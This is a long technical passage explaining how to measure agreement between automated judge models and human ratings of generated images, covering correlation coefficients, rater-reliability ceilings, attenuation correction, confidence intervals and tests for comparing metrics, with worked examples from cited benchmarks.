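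Pairwise accuracy also has weaknesses. In the ten-picture example, the judge model matches the panel on 28 of 45 pairs, or 62 percent. A model that gave every picture a 9 would match on 36 pairs, or 80 percent, without distinguishing any pictures. Deutsch and colleagues included a constant metric in their comparison for this reason, and it scored 0.534, while the best real metric scored 0.605. The best threshold also depends on the data. For Chinese–English, thresholds chosen on the 2021 test set did not carry over to 2022, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23 to 41 percent.

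Later papers disagree about how far to follow the proposal. Gao and colleagues accept it for detailed error marking but doubt that it suits Likert ratings, where ties may be less trustworthy. Their doubt applies to most image benchmarks. Two pictures may both average 4.33 from three raters, but a fourth rater could easily separate them, so a judge model should get little credit for reproducing the tie. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that tie calibration is unreliable, and calls for more research. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) questions the use of rank correlation on Likert data in general. People who rate items from 1 to 5 are not trying to rank them against each other, and with 100 items, at least 20 must share a rating.

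Two years later, Dilanni and Deutsch objected that pairwise accuracy, like τ, ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a tiny difference in human scores can count as much as a large one. They propose computing Pearson r on the score differences between translations of the same text. To check this measure, they treated second and third rounds of human scoring as if they were metrics, assuming that people should beat software. On English–German data from 2023, their measure ranked the two human rounds first and second, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. As with any use of Pearson r, a single extreme value can distort the result.

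### Fitting a curve before computing Pearson

Research on image and video quality, where the abbreviations PLCC and SRCC are common, has its own way of dealing with bends. Researchers often fit a smooth rising curve that converts automated scores into predicted panel means, and then compute Pearson r between the predictions and the actual panel means. A common choice is the S-shaped logistic curve:

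f(x) = b₂ + (b₁ − b₂) / (1 + e^(−(x − b₃)/b₄))

Here b₁ and b₂ are the highest and lowest predictions, b₃ is the midpoint, and b₄, a positive number, sets how gradual the rise is. The software fits the four values to bring the curve as close as possible to the panel means. This step is used because the units of an automated score are arbitrary and people's ratings tend to crowd together at the ends of the scale, so a curved relationship between the two does not necessarily mean that the metric is poor.

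In the first example, just squaring the scores raises Pearson's r from 0.95 to 0.98, and mapping them through a rising curve that fits all six dots would raise it to 1. Spearman's ρ is 1 in all three cases because neither change alters the order of the scores.

Fitting a curve can also make a poor judge model look better than it is. In the second example, the curve could rise steeply between scores of 1 and 6 and stay flat above 6. It would then predict 1.00 for picture G and 4.17 for each of the other four, which is the average of their human ratings. Pearson r would rise from 0.83 to 0.97, although the judge model still ranks the four good pictures in nearly the reverse order of the human ratings. With fewer pictures, a curve with four adjustable values can more easily fit the peculiarities of that set. Researchers can reduce this risk by fitting the curve on one set of pictures and computing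 r on another, and by also reporting r without the curve.

When a benchmark ranks generators by their average raw scores, the fitted r describes numbers that the leaderboard doesn't use. Suppose one generator's two pictures score 2 and 9, and another's score 5 and 7. The second generator has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the scores are converted into the panel means from the first example before averaging, the first generator has the higher average, 3.17 against 2.50.

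The label PLCC alone doesn't show whether the authors fitted a curve before computing the correlation. UmniBench's plot has a regression line through the dots, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its 0.828 comes from raw scores.

Readers should also check whether the score that was correlated with human ratings is the one on the leaderboard. *SciIR* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on scientific illustrations, using a judge model that answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each picture. Its correlation with human ratings uses the share of questions a picture passes, but its leaderboard uses a stricter score, under which one failed question fails the picture for that whole category. For Qwen-Image-2512, the strict score is 35 percent and the average pass rate is 65 percent. The strict score does not distinguish one failed question from five, so its correlation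 with the ratings could be quite different.

### What r squared means, and what counts as strong

The square of Pearson r is the share of the variance in panel means that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. For UmniBench, r is 0.828 and its square is 0.69, so the line accounts for 69 percent of the variance. The other 31 percent comes partly from the judge model's errors and partly from chance differences among raters. The 69 percent is not the share of pictures the judge model gets right.

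Prediction errors shrink by a smaller proportion than r². Their typical size is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the panel means. If that standard deviation were one rating point, an r of 0.828 would leave a typical error of about 0.56 points, compared with 1 point for someone who guessed the average every time. SANEval's two values of r, 0.222 with rounded panel means and 0.104 without rounding, correspond to about 5 percent and 1 percent of the variance. Squaring ρ gives the share of variance in the ranks, but squaring τ does not give a share of variance.

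Papers often call a correlation "moderate" or "strong", but no fixed threshold separates the two. UmniBench describes a Pearson r of 0.828 as strong agreement, and Ma and colleagues also use "strong" for 0.692, which accounts for 48 percent of the variance. The statistician Jacob Cohen's guideline, popular in psychology, counts 0.5 as large. In translation, Deutsch and colleagues describe the metric Metric-X as relatively strongly correlated with human scores, with a τ-b of 0.270 on their English–German data.

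The same label can't be used for all three coefficients either, because τ is usually lower than the other two. If scores and panel means both followed a bell curve, a Pearson r of 0.69 would correspond to a τ of about 0.49. Ties can narrow the gap, and in the ten-picture example all three equal -0.11.

A comparison on the same pictures is more informative than a label. Ma and colleagues had three graduate researchers rate 200 generated pictures from 1 to 5, then compared four automated scores with their average ratings.

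| Automated score | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.345 | 0.315 | 0.231 |
| VIEScore | 0.412 | 0.389 | 0.313 |
| VQAScore | 0.457 | 0.410 | 0.342 |
| Checklist | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.596 |

The checklist leads on every coefficient, and the other three stay in the same order, so its lead doesn't depend on which coefficient is used. The table doesn't show whether 0.692 is good enough for a particular use.

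### Choosing a coefficient

The history of machine translation shows that researchers can have good reasons to change coefficients more than once. The field's main annual workshop, WMT, originally used Spearman to compare automatic metrics with human scores for whole translation systems. It announced that it would switch to Pearson for its 2014 contest. Mathur and colleagues explain that many systems had nearly equal scores, and Spearman harshly penalised metrics that put them in a different order.

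An invented example with five image generators shows the effect. Suppose their average human ratings are 2.00, 3.00, 4.00, 4.01 and 4.02, and their automated scores are 2.00, 3.00, 4.02, 4.01 and 4.00. The judge model's scores reverse the order of the last three generators, whose human ratings are nearly equal. Pearson's r is 0.9999, but Spearman's ρ is 0.60 and Kendall's τ is 0.40.

A few outlying systems could inflate the Pearson correlation, and the workshop replaced it with pairwise accuracy in 2024. For whole systems, the workshop now uses a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each difference is, so that near-ties matter less.

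Each coefficient misses something, so many authors report two or three. Deutsch and colleagues recommend both Pearson and Kendall when a straight-line relationship and a correct order both matter. A ρ well above r suggests a curved relationship, as in the first example, and an r well above ρ suggests that a few extreme pictures dominate, as in the second. A scatter plot can confirm either suspicion. Similar values are reassuring only about these two problems, because a whole group of bad pictures can raise all three coefficients.

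Some authors choose one coefficient and explain why. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, test how well generators depict objects from 64 countries, such as Ghanaian dumplings. They report only Spearman because they want to know whether human ratings consistently rise with the automated score. Spearman suits their scores, many of which are similarities between vectors, measured in units that mean nothing to a rater. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) uses Kendall's τ-b because most of its human scores lie between 90 and 100, so outliers would strongly affect Pearson.

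There is also a statistical case for Pearson. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists three things to look for in a measure for comparing metrics: a clear meaning, the ability to tell metrics apart, and a stable ranking. Gao and colleagues tested the last two on 32 metrics and six collections of rated text. When they pooled all outputs, Pearson separated the metrics best and ranked them most consistently from one half of the data to the other. The advantage was small, though, with average consistency of 0.774 for Pearson, 0.770 for Spearman and 0.753 for Kendall. The tests also don't show whether Pearson measures the right quality in a metric.

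The choice therefore depends mainly on how people will use the score. Pearson r is the natural choice if readers will treat a ten-point gap as twice as important as a five-point gap, or if the benchmark averages scores over pictures. If only the order matters, Spearman ρ shows how closely the whole ranking matches the human one, and Kendall's τ is closer to measuring how often the judge model picks the better of two pictures. When ties are common, τ-b should be reported with the share of tied pairs, and pairwise accuracy with the result for a constant score. The judge model in the second example might be good enough for someone who only wants to discard failed pictures. It gives the one failure a 1 and everything else at least a 6, although its ρ is 0.10 and its τ is 0.

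## How the number of raters limits the correlation

If a panel mean is based on three people's ratings of a picture, three other people would usually have produced a slightly different mean. Even a judge model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible raters would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the panel means. The expected correlation for such a model is called the correlation ceiling. It depends on how consistent single ratings are and how many go into each mean, and researchers can estimate it from the ratings.

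### Deriving the ceiling

The standard model splits every rating into two parts:

rating = T + e

T is the picture's true average, the mean rating it would receive if everyone in the population of possible raters scored it. The error, e, is the difference between one person's rating and T, and it includes differences of taste as well as careless clicks. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, applies this model to essay marks and states its assumptions: errors average zero, are unrelated to T, and are unrelated between raters.

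The reliability of a single rating, R1, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T:

R1 = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)]

Suppose the true averages of a set of pictures have a variance of 0.64 and the errors have a variance of 0.96, so their standard deviations are 0.8 and about 1 rating point. R1 is then 0.64/(0.64 + 0.96), or 0.4. The expected correlation between two people's ratings of the same pictures is also 0.4, because the ratings share only T.

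Averaging k ratings leaves T unchanged and divides the error variance by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the mean is therefore Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)/k]. If we measure variance in units that make the total for one rating equal to 1, Var(T) becomes R1 and Var(e) becomes 1 − R1. Multiplying the top and bottom by k then gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

Rk = kR1 / [1 + (k − 1)R1]

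A perfect judge model outputs T for every picture. Its covariance with the panel mean is Var(T), since the errors are unrelated to T. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives its correlation:

r = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(panel mean)] = √[Var(T) / Var(panel mean)] = √Rk

The table shows the results for an R1 of 0.4.

| Ratings per image | Reliability of the mean, Rk | Correlation ceiling, √Rk |
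|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Going from one rating to three raises the ceiling by 0.19, while going from ten to 24 raises it by only 0.04. The ceiling is an expected value, so a study with few images can exceed it by chance. The derivation applies only to Pearson r. Spearman ρ usually has a similar ceiling, but there is no equally simple formula for it.

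### Ratings per image and people recruited

In these formulas, k is the number of ratings behind one image's mean. If a study recruits 24 people and collects three ratings per image, its ceiling at an R1 of 0.4 is 0.82. To reach 0.97, all 24 people would have to rate every image. Recruiting more people without collecting more ratings per image makes the results depend less on the tastes of a few individuals, but it doesn't make any image's mean more reliable.

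A study can have far more raters than ratings per item. In *SCRIBE*, a study of word meanings, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) recruited 921 participants to rate how strongly various properties apply to various concepts, but each item received only 8 to 20 ratings. For concepts shown without a surrounding sentence, the reliability of one rating was 0.40. With eight ratings per item, the number the researchers used, the reliability was 0.84 and the ceiling was 0.92. Putting 921 into the formula instead would have given a ceiling above 0.99.

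Researchers can also use the formula to plan a study, by solving it for the number of ratings needed to reach a chosen reliability:

k = Rk(1 − R1) / [R1(1 − Rk)]

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) did this for *PainterBench*, a benchmark in which language models turn a given shape into an original drawing. They wanted a reliability of at least 0.75 for the creativity ratings. In an earlier collection of human drawings, a single creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39, which would make five ratings enough. But after a pilot study, they settled on 12 ratings per drawing. The mean of those 12 had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.25 for a single rating. Researchers who take R1 from someone else's raters can therefore plan a panel that is far too small.

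### Intraclass correlation

Papers usually report reliability as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), written with two numbers, as in ICC(2,1). The first number identifies the study design, and the second is the number of ratings averaged, so a 1 there means a single rating.

ICC(1,k) suits studies in which different people rate different images. Strict and lenient raters then add noise to the panel means, and the coefficient counts these differences in severity as error. With the same number of ratings for every image, it compares the disagreement within images to the variance of the panel means:

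ICC(1,k) = 1 − (average variance of the ratings within an image / k) / Var(panel means)

ICC(2,k) is for studies in which the same k people rate every image and represent a larger pool of possible raters. It estimates differences in severity between raters separately from other error, but still counts them against reliability because other people from the pool might be stricter or more lenient. A third version, ICC(C,k), excludes these differences. It's the best guide to the ceiling on the correlation when the same people rate every image, because severity then has no effect on the correlation and the square root of ICC(2,k) can slightly underestimate the ceiling.

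The two reliabilities from *Vision2Code*, 0.753 for one rater and 0.924 for the mean of four, are ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,4). The Spearman–Brown formula gives the second from the first, since 4 × 0.753 / (1 + 3 × 0.753) = 0.924. The ceiling on a judge model's expected correlation with the mean ratings is the square root of 0.924, or 0.96. The better of the benchmark's two judge models had a Pearson correlation of 0.849 with the mean ratings, so most of the gap below 1 comes from the judge model rather than the raters. With one rating per example, the same judge model's expected correlation would be about 0.77.

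Like Krippendorff's alpha, an ICC depends on how much the images differ. The same raters would have a lower ICC on a set of similar images, and the ceiling on the correlation would be lower too.

### Working backwards from UmniBench

*UmniBench* (2025) reports neither an ICC nor the individual ratings, so a reader can't calculate its ceiling. But its Pearson correlation of 0.828 shows how reliable the ratings must have been at the least. If no judge model can be expected to exceed √Rk, then Rk was at least 0.828², or 0.686. Solving Spearman–Brown for the reliability of one rating gives:

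R1 = Rk / [k − (k − 1)Rk]

If three people rated each case, R1 was at least 0.686 / (3 − 2 × 0.686), or about 0.42. The minimum would be about 0.08 with 24 ratings per case and about 0.69 with one.

The figure of 0.42 assumes that three different people rated each case, that their errors were unrelated to one another and to the automated score, and that there were enough cases that 0.828 was not due to chance. However, "the three ratings" could also naturally mean one rating for each of a case's three pictures. The human score for the case would then still need a reliability of 0.69, but Spearman–Brown would not convert this into a figure for one rater, because the ratings would be of different pictures.

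The minimum also assumes a perfect judge model. If the automated score correlated at 0.9 with the true averages, Rk would have to be (0.828/0.9)², or 0.85, and R1 about 0.65. An R1 of 0.65 is plausible, since a single Vision2Code rating had a reliability of 0.753. The reported correlation is therefore possible with three raters per case, but only if they were fairly consistent.

### Unequal numbers of ratings

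The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every image has the same number of ratings. Many studies don't meet this condition, and using the average number of ratings makes the ceiling too high. Suppose R1 is 0.4, as before, and half the images have three ratings while the other half have 12. The formula gives a ceiling of 0.91 for the average of 7.5 ratings, but the correct value is 0.87, because having three ratings instead of 7.5 adds more noise than having 12 removes.

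Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives a ceiling that allows for unequal numbers of ratings, and also for some items causing more disagreement than others. The variance of the panel means is the variance of the true averages plus the average noise in a panel mean. If image i has mᵢ ratings and their variance is sᵢ², the noise in its mean is about sᵢ²/mᵢ. Subtracting the average noise over all n images leaves an estimate of the variance of the true averages:

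Var(T) ≈ Var(panel means) − (1/n) Σ sᵢ²/mᵢ

ρ-Perfect is the square root of this estimate divided by the variance of the panel means. In the example, the noise variance is 0.32 for images with three ratings and 0.08 for those with 12, so the average is 0.20. The panel means have a variance of 0.84, and √(0.64/0.84) is 0.87. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

Nobody can observe a perfect predictor, so Cumlin tested ρ-Perfect indirectly. If two similar panels rate the same items, the expected correlation between their means is Var(T)/Var(panel means), which is ρ-Perfect squared. Cumlin knew of no public collection rated by two separate panels, and therefore split the raters of existing collections into two random halves and used the ratings from one half to predict its correlation with the other.

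| Collection | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The predictions are close for three of the collections and somewhat low for SOMOS. On MovieLens, where films have between 5 and 583 ratings, ICC(2,k) gave 0.898, but the two halves correlated at only 0.728. The test shows that ρ-Perfect handles noise and unequal numbers of ratings well, but it can't reveal a bias that all the raters share, because both halves would contain it.

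Cumlin then applied the measure to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a speech recording sounds. The test set had 2,500 recordings with five ratings each.

| Recordings | Model's Pearson r | ρ-Perfect | r divided by ρ-Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.92 |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 0.56 |

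For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation of 0.392 is low partly because the panel means are unreliable. Even a perfect model would be expected to reach only 0.701. But the model reaches only 56 percent of that ceiling, compared with 92 percent for the whole set, so it is also worse at these recordings. A ceiling can be low because people disagreed more about a group of recordings or because the recordings differed less from one another, and ρ-Perfect alone does not show which.

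### Correcting a correlation for rater noise

Dividing a correlation by its ceiling, as in the last column of the table, is called correction for attenuation. The result estimates how well the automated score would correlate with the true averages:

corrected r = observed r / √Rk

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the correction to test a program that sorts street photographs into three classes of perceived risk. Participants in 70 sessions gave 3,669 ratings of how safe they would feel at the places shown in 494 photographs. The researchers repeatedly split each photograph's raters into two random halves, and the mean ratings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.356. Spearman–Brown with k = 2 converts this into a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings. The paper gives the ceiling as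 0.737, although the square root of 0.525 is 0.725. The program's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.262, and dividing by either ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.36.

The study also shows why the correction makes sense. The same program's correlation with individual ratings was only 0.125, half its correlation with the mean ratings. The paper estimates the ceiling for a single rating at 0.366, so the corrected value is 0.34, almost the same as for the means.

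Corrected correlations are easy to misuse, most directly by using the wrong reliability in the correction. Suppose the agreement between individual raters, R1, is 0.4, each image has three ratings, and the observed correlation is 0.70. Dividing by √R3, where R3 is the reliability of the three-rating mean, gives 0.86. Dividing by √R1 instead gives 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. Even the right reliability is only an estimate, and when it is low, a small error in it changes the corrected correlation a lot.

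The correction can also make noisy data look better than they are. Careless raters lower both the observed correlation and the ceiling, so a study with poor ratings can still report a high share of its ceiling. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, the automated scores had a correlation of 0.73 with people's ratings of isolated concepts and 0.69 when a sentence played down the property in question. Correction raised these values to 0.80 and 0.81, reversing their order. The intervals overlap almost completely, so neither order means much, but a paper that reported only the corrected values would hide the lower raw correlation.

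Rater noise does not explain every low correlation. Parkinson and colleagues tested a second program that had done 44 percent better on their original benchmark, but it correlated with the street ratings at 0.250, about the same as the first program. They suggest that a shared external constraint may limit both programs. Rater noise can't be that constraint, because both correlations are far below the ceiling of more than 0.7. The two programs also correlated with each other at only 0.155, so they were not making the same predictions.

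The correction also assumes that the judge model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If the developers trained the judge model on the same ratings they use to test it, it may have learned some of the raters' errors, which would make the corrected correlation too high. A paper should therefore report the raw correlation first, then the corrected one along with the reliability value used to calculate it.

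### Agreement between raters is not the ceiling

Many papers treat the correlation between two human raters as the highest correlation a judge model could reach with the panel's mean rating. The true ceiling is usually much higher, because noise in both raters' scores lowers the correlation between them. A judge model can predict the panel mean without adding noise of its own, and averaging has already removed some of the raters' noise from that mean.

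In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated how well ten captions described their images, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.654, but the mean scores of all eight had a correlation of 0.931 with the average ratings that other people had given the same image-caption pairs in an earlier dataset.

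The paper prints all 80 ratings, eight for each of ten pairs, so readers can calculate the ceiling on the correlation. ICC(1,1) is 0.65 and ICC(1,8) is 0.94, which gives a ceiling of 0.97. The observed correlation of 0.931 is lower because the earlier averages, based on about 4.4 ratings per pair, are also noisy. If the earlier raters were as consistent as these eight, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.91, close to the observed value. Ten pairs are too few for an accurate estimate, but moderate agreement between individual raters is clearly compatible with a very reliable mean.

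Uto also gives the expected correlation between the panel mean and one more rater who is as consistent as the panel's members, which is √(R1 × Rk). If two raters correlate at 0.40 (R1) and each image has three ratings, an additional rater would correlate with the panel mean at 0.52, and the ceiling would be 0.82. A judge model with a correlation of 0.60 would then predict the panel mean better than one human rater, but would still be well below the ceiling.

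Uto calculated all three figures for essays by English learners, using a measure of agreement that also penalises scores that are too high or too low overall. Averaged over six qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, agreement between two raters was 0.50, the expected agreement between the panel and a model as consistent as one human was 0.58, and the ceiling was 0.82. An automated marker based on the language model BERT scored 0.54, which is higher than the first figure but lower than the second.

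Researchers can also measure a typical rater's performance directly, by correlating each person's ratings with the mean of everyone else's. The mean has to leave out the person's own ratings, because including them inflates the correlation. If three people rated at random, each person's ratings would still correlate at 0.58 with a mean that included them. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report the typical rater's correlation alongside √ICC(1,k), and explain that only √ICC(1,k) describes an ideal model. Several of the 16 language models they tested matched or exceeded the typical rater for some categories.

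### How noisy labels flatter a judge model

Elangovan and colleagues show how comparing a model with human agreement can hide its mistakes. In one test, they had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet label whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Five people had already labeled each pair, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

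| Sentence pairs | Share of all pairs | Agreement among people | Agreement of the model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all pairs, the model appears to agree with the human raters slightly better than they agree with one another. This advantage comes entirely from pairs on which the raters disagreed. When all five raters gave the same answer, the model's agreement with them was only 0.83, so it made mistakes that rater noise can't explain.

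The comparison method explains part of this pattern. The first column of alphas compares individual people with each other, while the second compares the model with the majority of five people, which is less noisy than one person's rating. Agreement in the unanimous group is 1.00 by definition, but a sixth person would probably have disagreed with at least one answer. The useful result is therefore the 0.83, because a good model should be most likely to get these pairs right.

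Elangovan and colleagues make the same point with a simulated rater that picks labels at random. Suppose two people answer yes or no to each item, and we look only at the items on which they disagree. Their agreement on these items is zero, while a random answer always matches one of them. The random rater therefore agrees with each person half the time on average, and appears to do better than the people.

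They recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. Image benchmarks could do this too, but when ratings run from 1 to 5, the pictures with the most agreement tend to lie at the ends of the scale, because a picture can have a mean of 1 or 5 only if everyone agrees. In the study by Minni and colleagues, all eight people agreed on the ratings of three of the ten captions, which were 1, 1 and 5. A judge model can easily get a high correlation on such a group, because it only has to separate very bad pictures from very good ones. If the automated scores and the panel means use the same scale, the average distance between them is also worth reporting for these groups.

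### What more raters cannot fix

Adding raters removes only errors that differ from person to person. If every rater makes the same mistake about a picture, it stays in the panel mean however large the panel is. This could happen if a study shows pictures so small that nobody notices a sixth finger, or if its instructions lead everyone to overlook the background.

Mistakes that all raters share count as reliable variance. Suppose the variance in ratings has three unrelated parts, with 0.64 from the scores that pictures deserve under the study's instructions, 0.16 from mistakes shared by all raters, and 0.80 from individual errors. The true averages include the shared mistakes, so their variance is 0.80, and R1 is 0.80/1.60, or 0.5. With 24 ratings per picture, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.98. But a judge model that gave every picture the score it deserved would correlate with the panel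 means at only 0.88, while one that made the same mistakes as the raters would reach 0.98 and look better. Uto also warns that the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one if raters share a bias. Finding such a bias takes outside evidence, such as a second panel that works under different conditions, or experts who check a sample of the pictures closely.

Larger panels also don't resolve real disagreement between groups. Suppose one group would rate a picture 5 and another would rate it 1. A panel with 18 people from the first group and six from the second has a mean of 4, while an evenly mixed panel has a mean of 3. Recruiting more people in the same proportions makes either mean more stable, but it can't show which mixture is right. Parkinson and colleagues note that their own ceiling limits agreement with the population that took part, not with a universal observer.

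Their data also show why groups are hard to compare. The program had a correlation of 0.261 with the ratings of participants who identified as women or girls, and 0.138 with those of the other participants who answered the question. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. The second group gave fewer ratings, 1,263 compared with 2,374, which lowers the ceiling on its correlation. If the program served both groups equally well and their ratings were equally consistent, the smaller number of ratings alone would reduce the second correlation to about 0.2. A benchmark that reports results by group therefore needs a separate ceiling for each group.

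When raters disagree for good reasons, their average rating may be the wrong target. Elangovan and colleagues propose using binned Jensen-Shannon divergence in such cases, which compares the distributions of human and machine ratings instead of their averages.

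## How many images are needed, and how to compare two metrics

Using few raters lowers the expected correlation because the mean rating for each image is noisy, and adding images doesn't raise it again. If there are few images, the correlation can also come out too high or too low, depending on which ones the study includes.

Suppose a judge model's scores correlate at 0.90 with the true average ratings, single ratings have a reliability of 0.4, and each image gets three ratings. The expected correlation with the three-rating averages is then 0.73. The observed correlation would fall between 0.51 and 0.87 in 95 percent of studies with 30 images, and between 0.72 and 0.75 in 95 percent of studies with 5,000 images. The larger studies measure agreement with the three-rating averages precisely, but their results are still far below 0.90.

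### Fisher's transformation

A 95 percent confidence interval expresses the error from having a limited number of images. If researchers repeated a study many times with new images, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the correlation for the whole population of such images. The usual method for a Pearson r starts by converting it with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The conversion is needed because r can't exceed 1, so an estimate of a high correlation can fall further below the true value than above it. On the z scale the errors are roughly symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3) for n images.

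For UmniBench's r of 0.828, z is 1.182. With 100 images, the margin is 1.96/√97, or 0.199, so the interval for z runs from 0.983 to 1.381. Converting both ends back to r gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.88.

| Images | 95% interval for r = 0.828 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.67 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.71 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many images. UmniBench does not state how many cases the volunteers rated, so readers can't tell which row applies. If they rated all 533 cases, the interval would be 0.80 to 0.85.

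*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the adjustments for the other coefficients. The margin is √(1 + ρ²/2) times as wide for Spearman and √0.437 times as wide for Kendall, which also uses n − 4 in place of n − 3. With 100 images, UmniBench's ρ of 0.808 would have an interval of 0.71 to 0.87. The method assumes that the images are independent of one another and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, which ratings crowded at the top of a scale do not.

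### P-values and shaded bands

Many papers test a correlation against zero, but with enough images even a very weak relationship gives a small p-value. SANEval's correlation of 0.222 on 500 images is weak, with a confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.30, yet its p-value is below one in a million. Without rounding, the benchmark's correlation was 0.104, which still has a p-value of 0.02.

*PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for removing objects from visual media, reports intervals for its metric's correlations with human rankings and stresses that they lie well above zero, with p below 0.001. Few readers would have suspected that the metric was unrelated to human rankings, so ruling this out adds little. It's more useful to compare the lower end of the interval with a value that matters, such as the lowest correlation acceptable for the intended use.

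The shaded band around UmniBench's regression line can't replace an interval for r either, because it narrows as images are added, however widely the dots scatter around the line. Suppose the panel means have a standard deviation of one rating point. With 500 images, the band at the middle of the plot extends about 0.05 points above and below the line if r is 0.828, and about 0.09 points if r is 0.222. Both bands look narrow, so a narrow band doesn't show that the correlation is strong.

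### Images that share a prompt, a generator or a rater

Benchmarks usually give the same prompts to several generators, so their images are not independent. A prompt for one dog is easy for every generator, and a judge model that misreads an unusual phrase may misjudge every image made from it. Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 images, five for each of 160 prompts. The interval for its Spearman correlation of 0.60 would be 0.55 to 0.65 if all 800 images were independent, but 0.48 to 0.70 if the five images for a prompt were no more informative than one. Images from the same generator can also share peculiarities, which could widen the interval further.

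Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in r with a bootstrap. In the simplest version, a program randomly draws as many images as the study has, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear several times and others not at all. It computes r for the drawn images, repeats the process 10,000 times, and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of the results.

When images share a prompt or a generator, the program has to draw them in whole groups. In a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each generator, it draws rows and columns with replacement and keeps the images where they cross. It then draws raters with replacement, recalculates the panel means from their ratings, and computes r. Resampling only the prompts gives an interval for the same generators and raters on new prompts. Resampling generators as well extends the interval to other generators of the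 same kind, though a study with four or five generators can only crudely estimate how much generators vary.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested these choices on three collections of rated summaries, where summarization systems correspond to generators and source texts to prompts. They randomly split the systems and texts in half, calculated a 95 percent interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. For correlations computed within each text and then averaged, the interval contained the other half's correlation 62 to 73 percent of the time when they resampled only texts, 72 to 73 percent when they resampled only systems, and 88 to 93 percent when they resampled both.

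They took 95 percent as the target, which is too strict because the correlation in the second half is also an estimate. An accurate 95 percent interval would contain an equally noisy second estimate only about 83 percent of the time. Measured against 83 percent, resampling both made the intervals slightly too wide, while resampling only one made them too narrow.

Treating ratings as independent when one person rates many items also makes results look more certain than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a copy with 30 percent of its answers randomly altered. One dataset had 350 chatbot conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation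 drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when it drew the same raters for all of them. In a dataset of social media comments, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. Resampling whole batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference from 500 to 2,500.

Resampling raters can make the interval too low when each image has only three, because drawing three ratings from three with replacement adds noise to panel means that are already noisy. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.65 would average only about 0.59 across the resamples. Researchers should therefore compare the average correlation across resamples with the original r and correct for a large gap.

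*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) reports a suitable analysis for image ratings. It tests whether the prediction errors of image and video generators follow people's five-point ratings of how natural a picture looks. Fukiage computed the intervals from 10,000 resamples of participants and scenes. For comparisons across the 25 generators, Fukiage also resampled whole model families, because two versions of Stable Diffusion are not independent evidence about generators in general.

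### Testing whether one metric beats another

When two metrics score the same images, their correlations with the panel means are not independent, because both use the same ratings and a sample with many easy pictures may raise both. Comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this dependence and can miss a real difference.

Suppose metric A has a correlation of 0.70 with the panel means of 100 images, and metric B has 0.60. Their intervals, 0.58 to 0.79 and 0.46 to 0.71, overlap widely. Williams' test also uses rAB, the correlation between the two metrics' scores:

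t = (rA − rB) × √{(n − 1)(1 + rAB) / [2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (rA + rB)²(1 − rAB)³/4]}

K = 1 − rA² − rB² − rAB² + 2 × rA × rB × rAB

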